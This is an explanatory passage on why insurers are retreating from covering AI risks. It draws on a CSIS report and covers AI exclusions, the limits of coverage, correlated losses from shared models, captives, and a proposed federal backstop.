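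The fullest account of insurers' withdrawal from AI coverage is *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington research institute CSIS. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such requests. A standard exclusion that any insurer can adopt took effect on 1 January 2026. Insurers don't necessarily use the exclusions they are allowed, though, and AIG has said that it has no current plans to apply its own.

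Insurers cover some AI risks. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated, and CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026. But specialist policies usually pay no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, while Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

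The industry gives common failure as one of its reasons. Chubb, a large insurer, warns in its guide for risk managers that AI losses may become "more correlated and systemic". Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers couldn't afford a mistake by one AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Thousands of unrelated companies use the same few models, so an insurer with customers in every industry may be less diversified than it looks.

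Correlation isn't the only reason insurers are wary of covering AI, and CSIS doesn't treat it as the most fundamental. Insurers can't see which models their customers use or how carefully they use them, and they have few past claims from which to set a price. Claims over the same kind of failure, a system confidently producing something false, have included one for 812 Canadian dollars against an airline and one for $110 million against Google. In its filing, AIG stressed the breadth of the technology and the likelihood of more claims. Better records and inspections would help with these problems even if they did nothing about correlation.

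Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a *captive*, an insurance company that a firm owns to insure itself. As CSIS points out, a captive divides up the firm's own money and adds no new capacity to the market. A clan fund without outside reinsurance would have the same limitation. For the largest correlated losses, CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop like the one for nuclear power. It notes that the nuclear scheme covers roughly a hundred reactors at known sites under a single regulator. Instances of an AI model can run anywhere, and nobody keeps a complete list of them.
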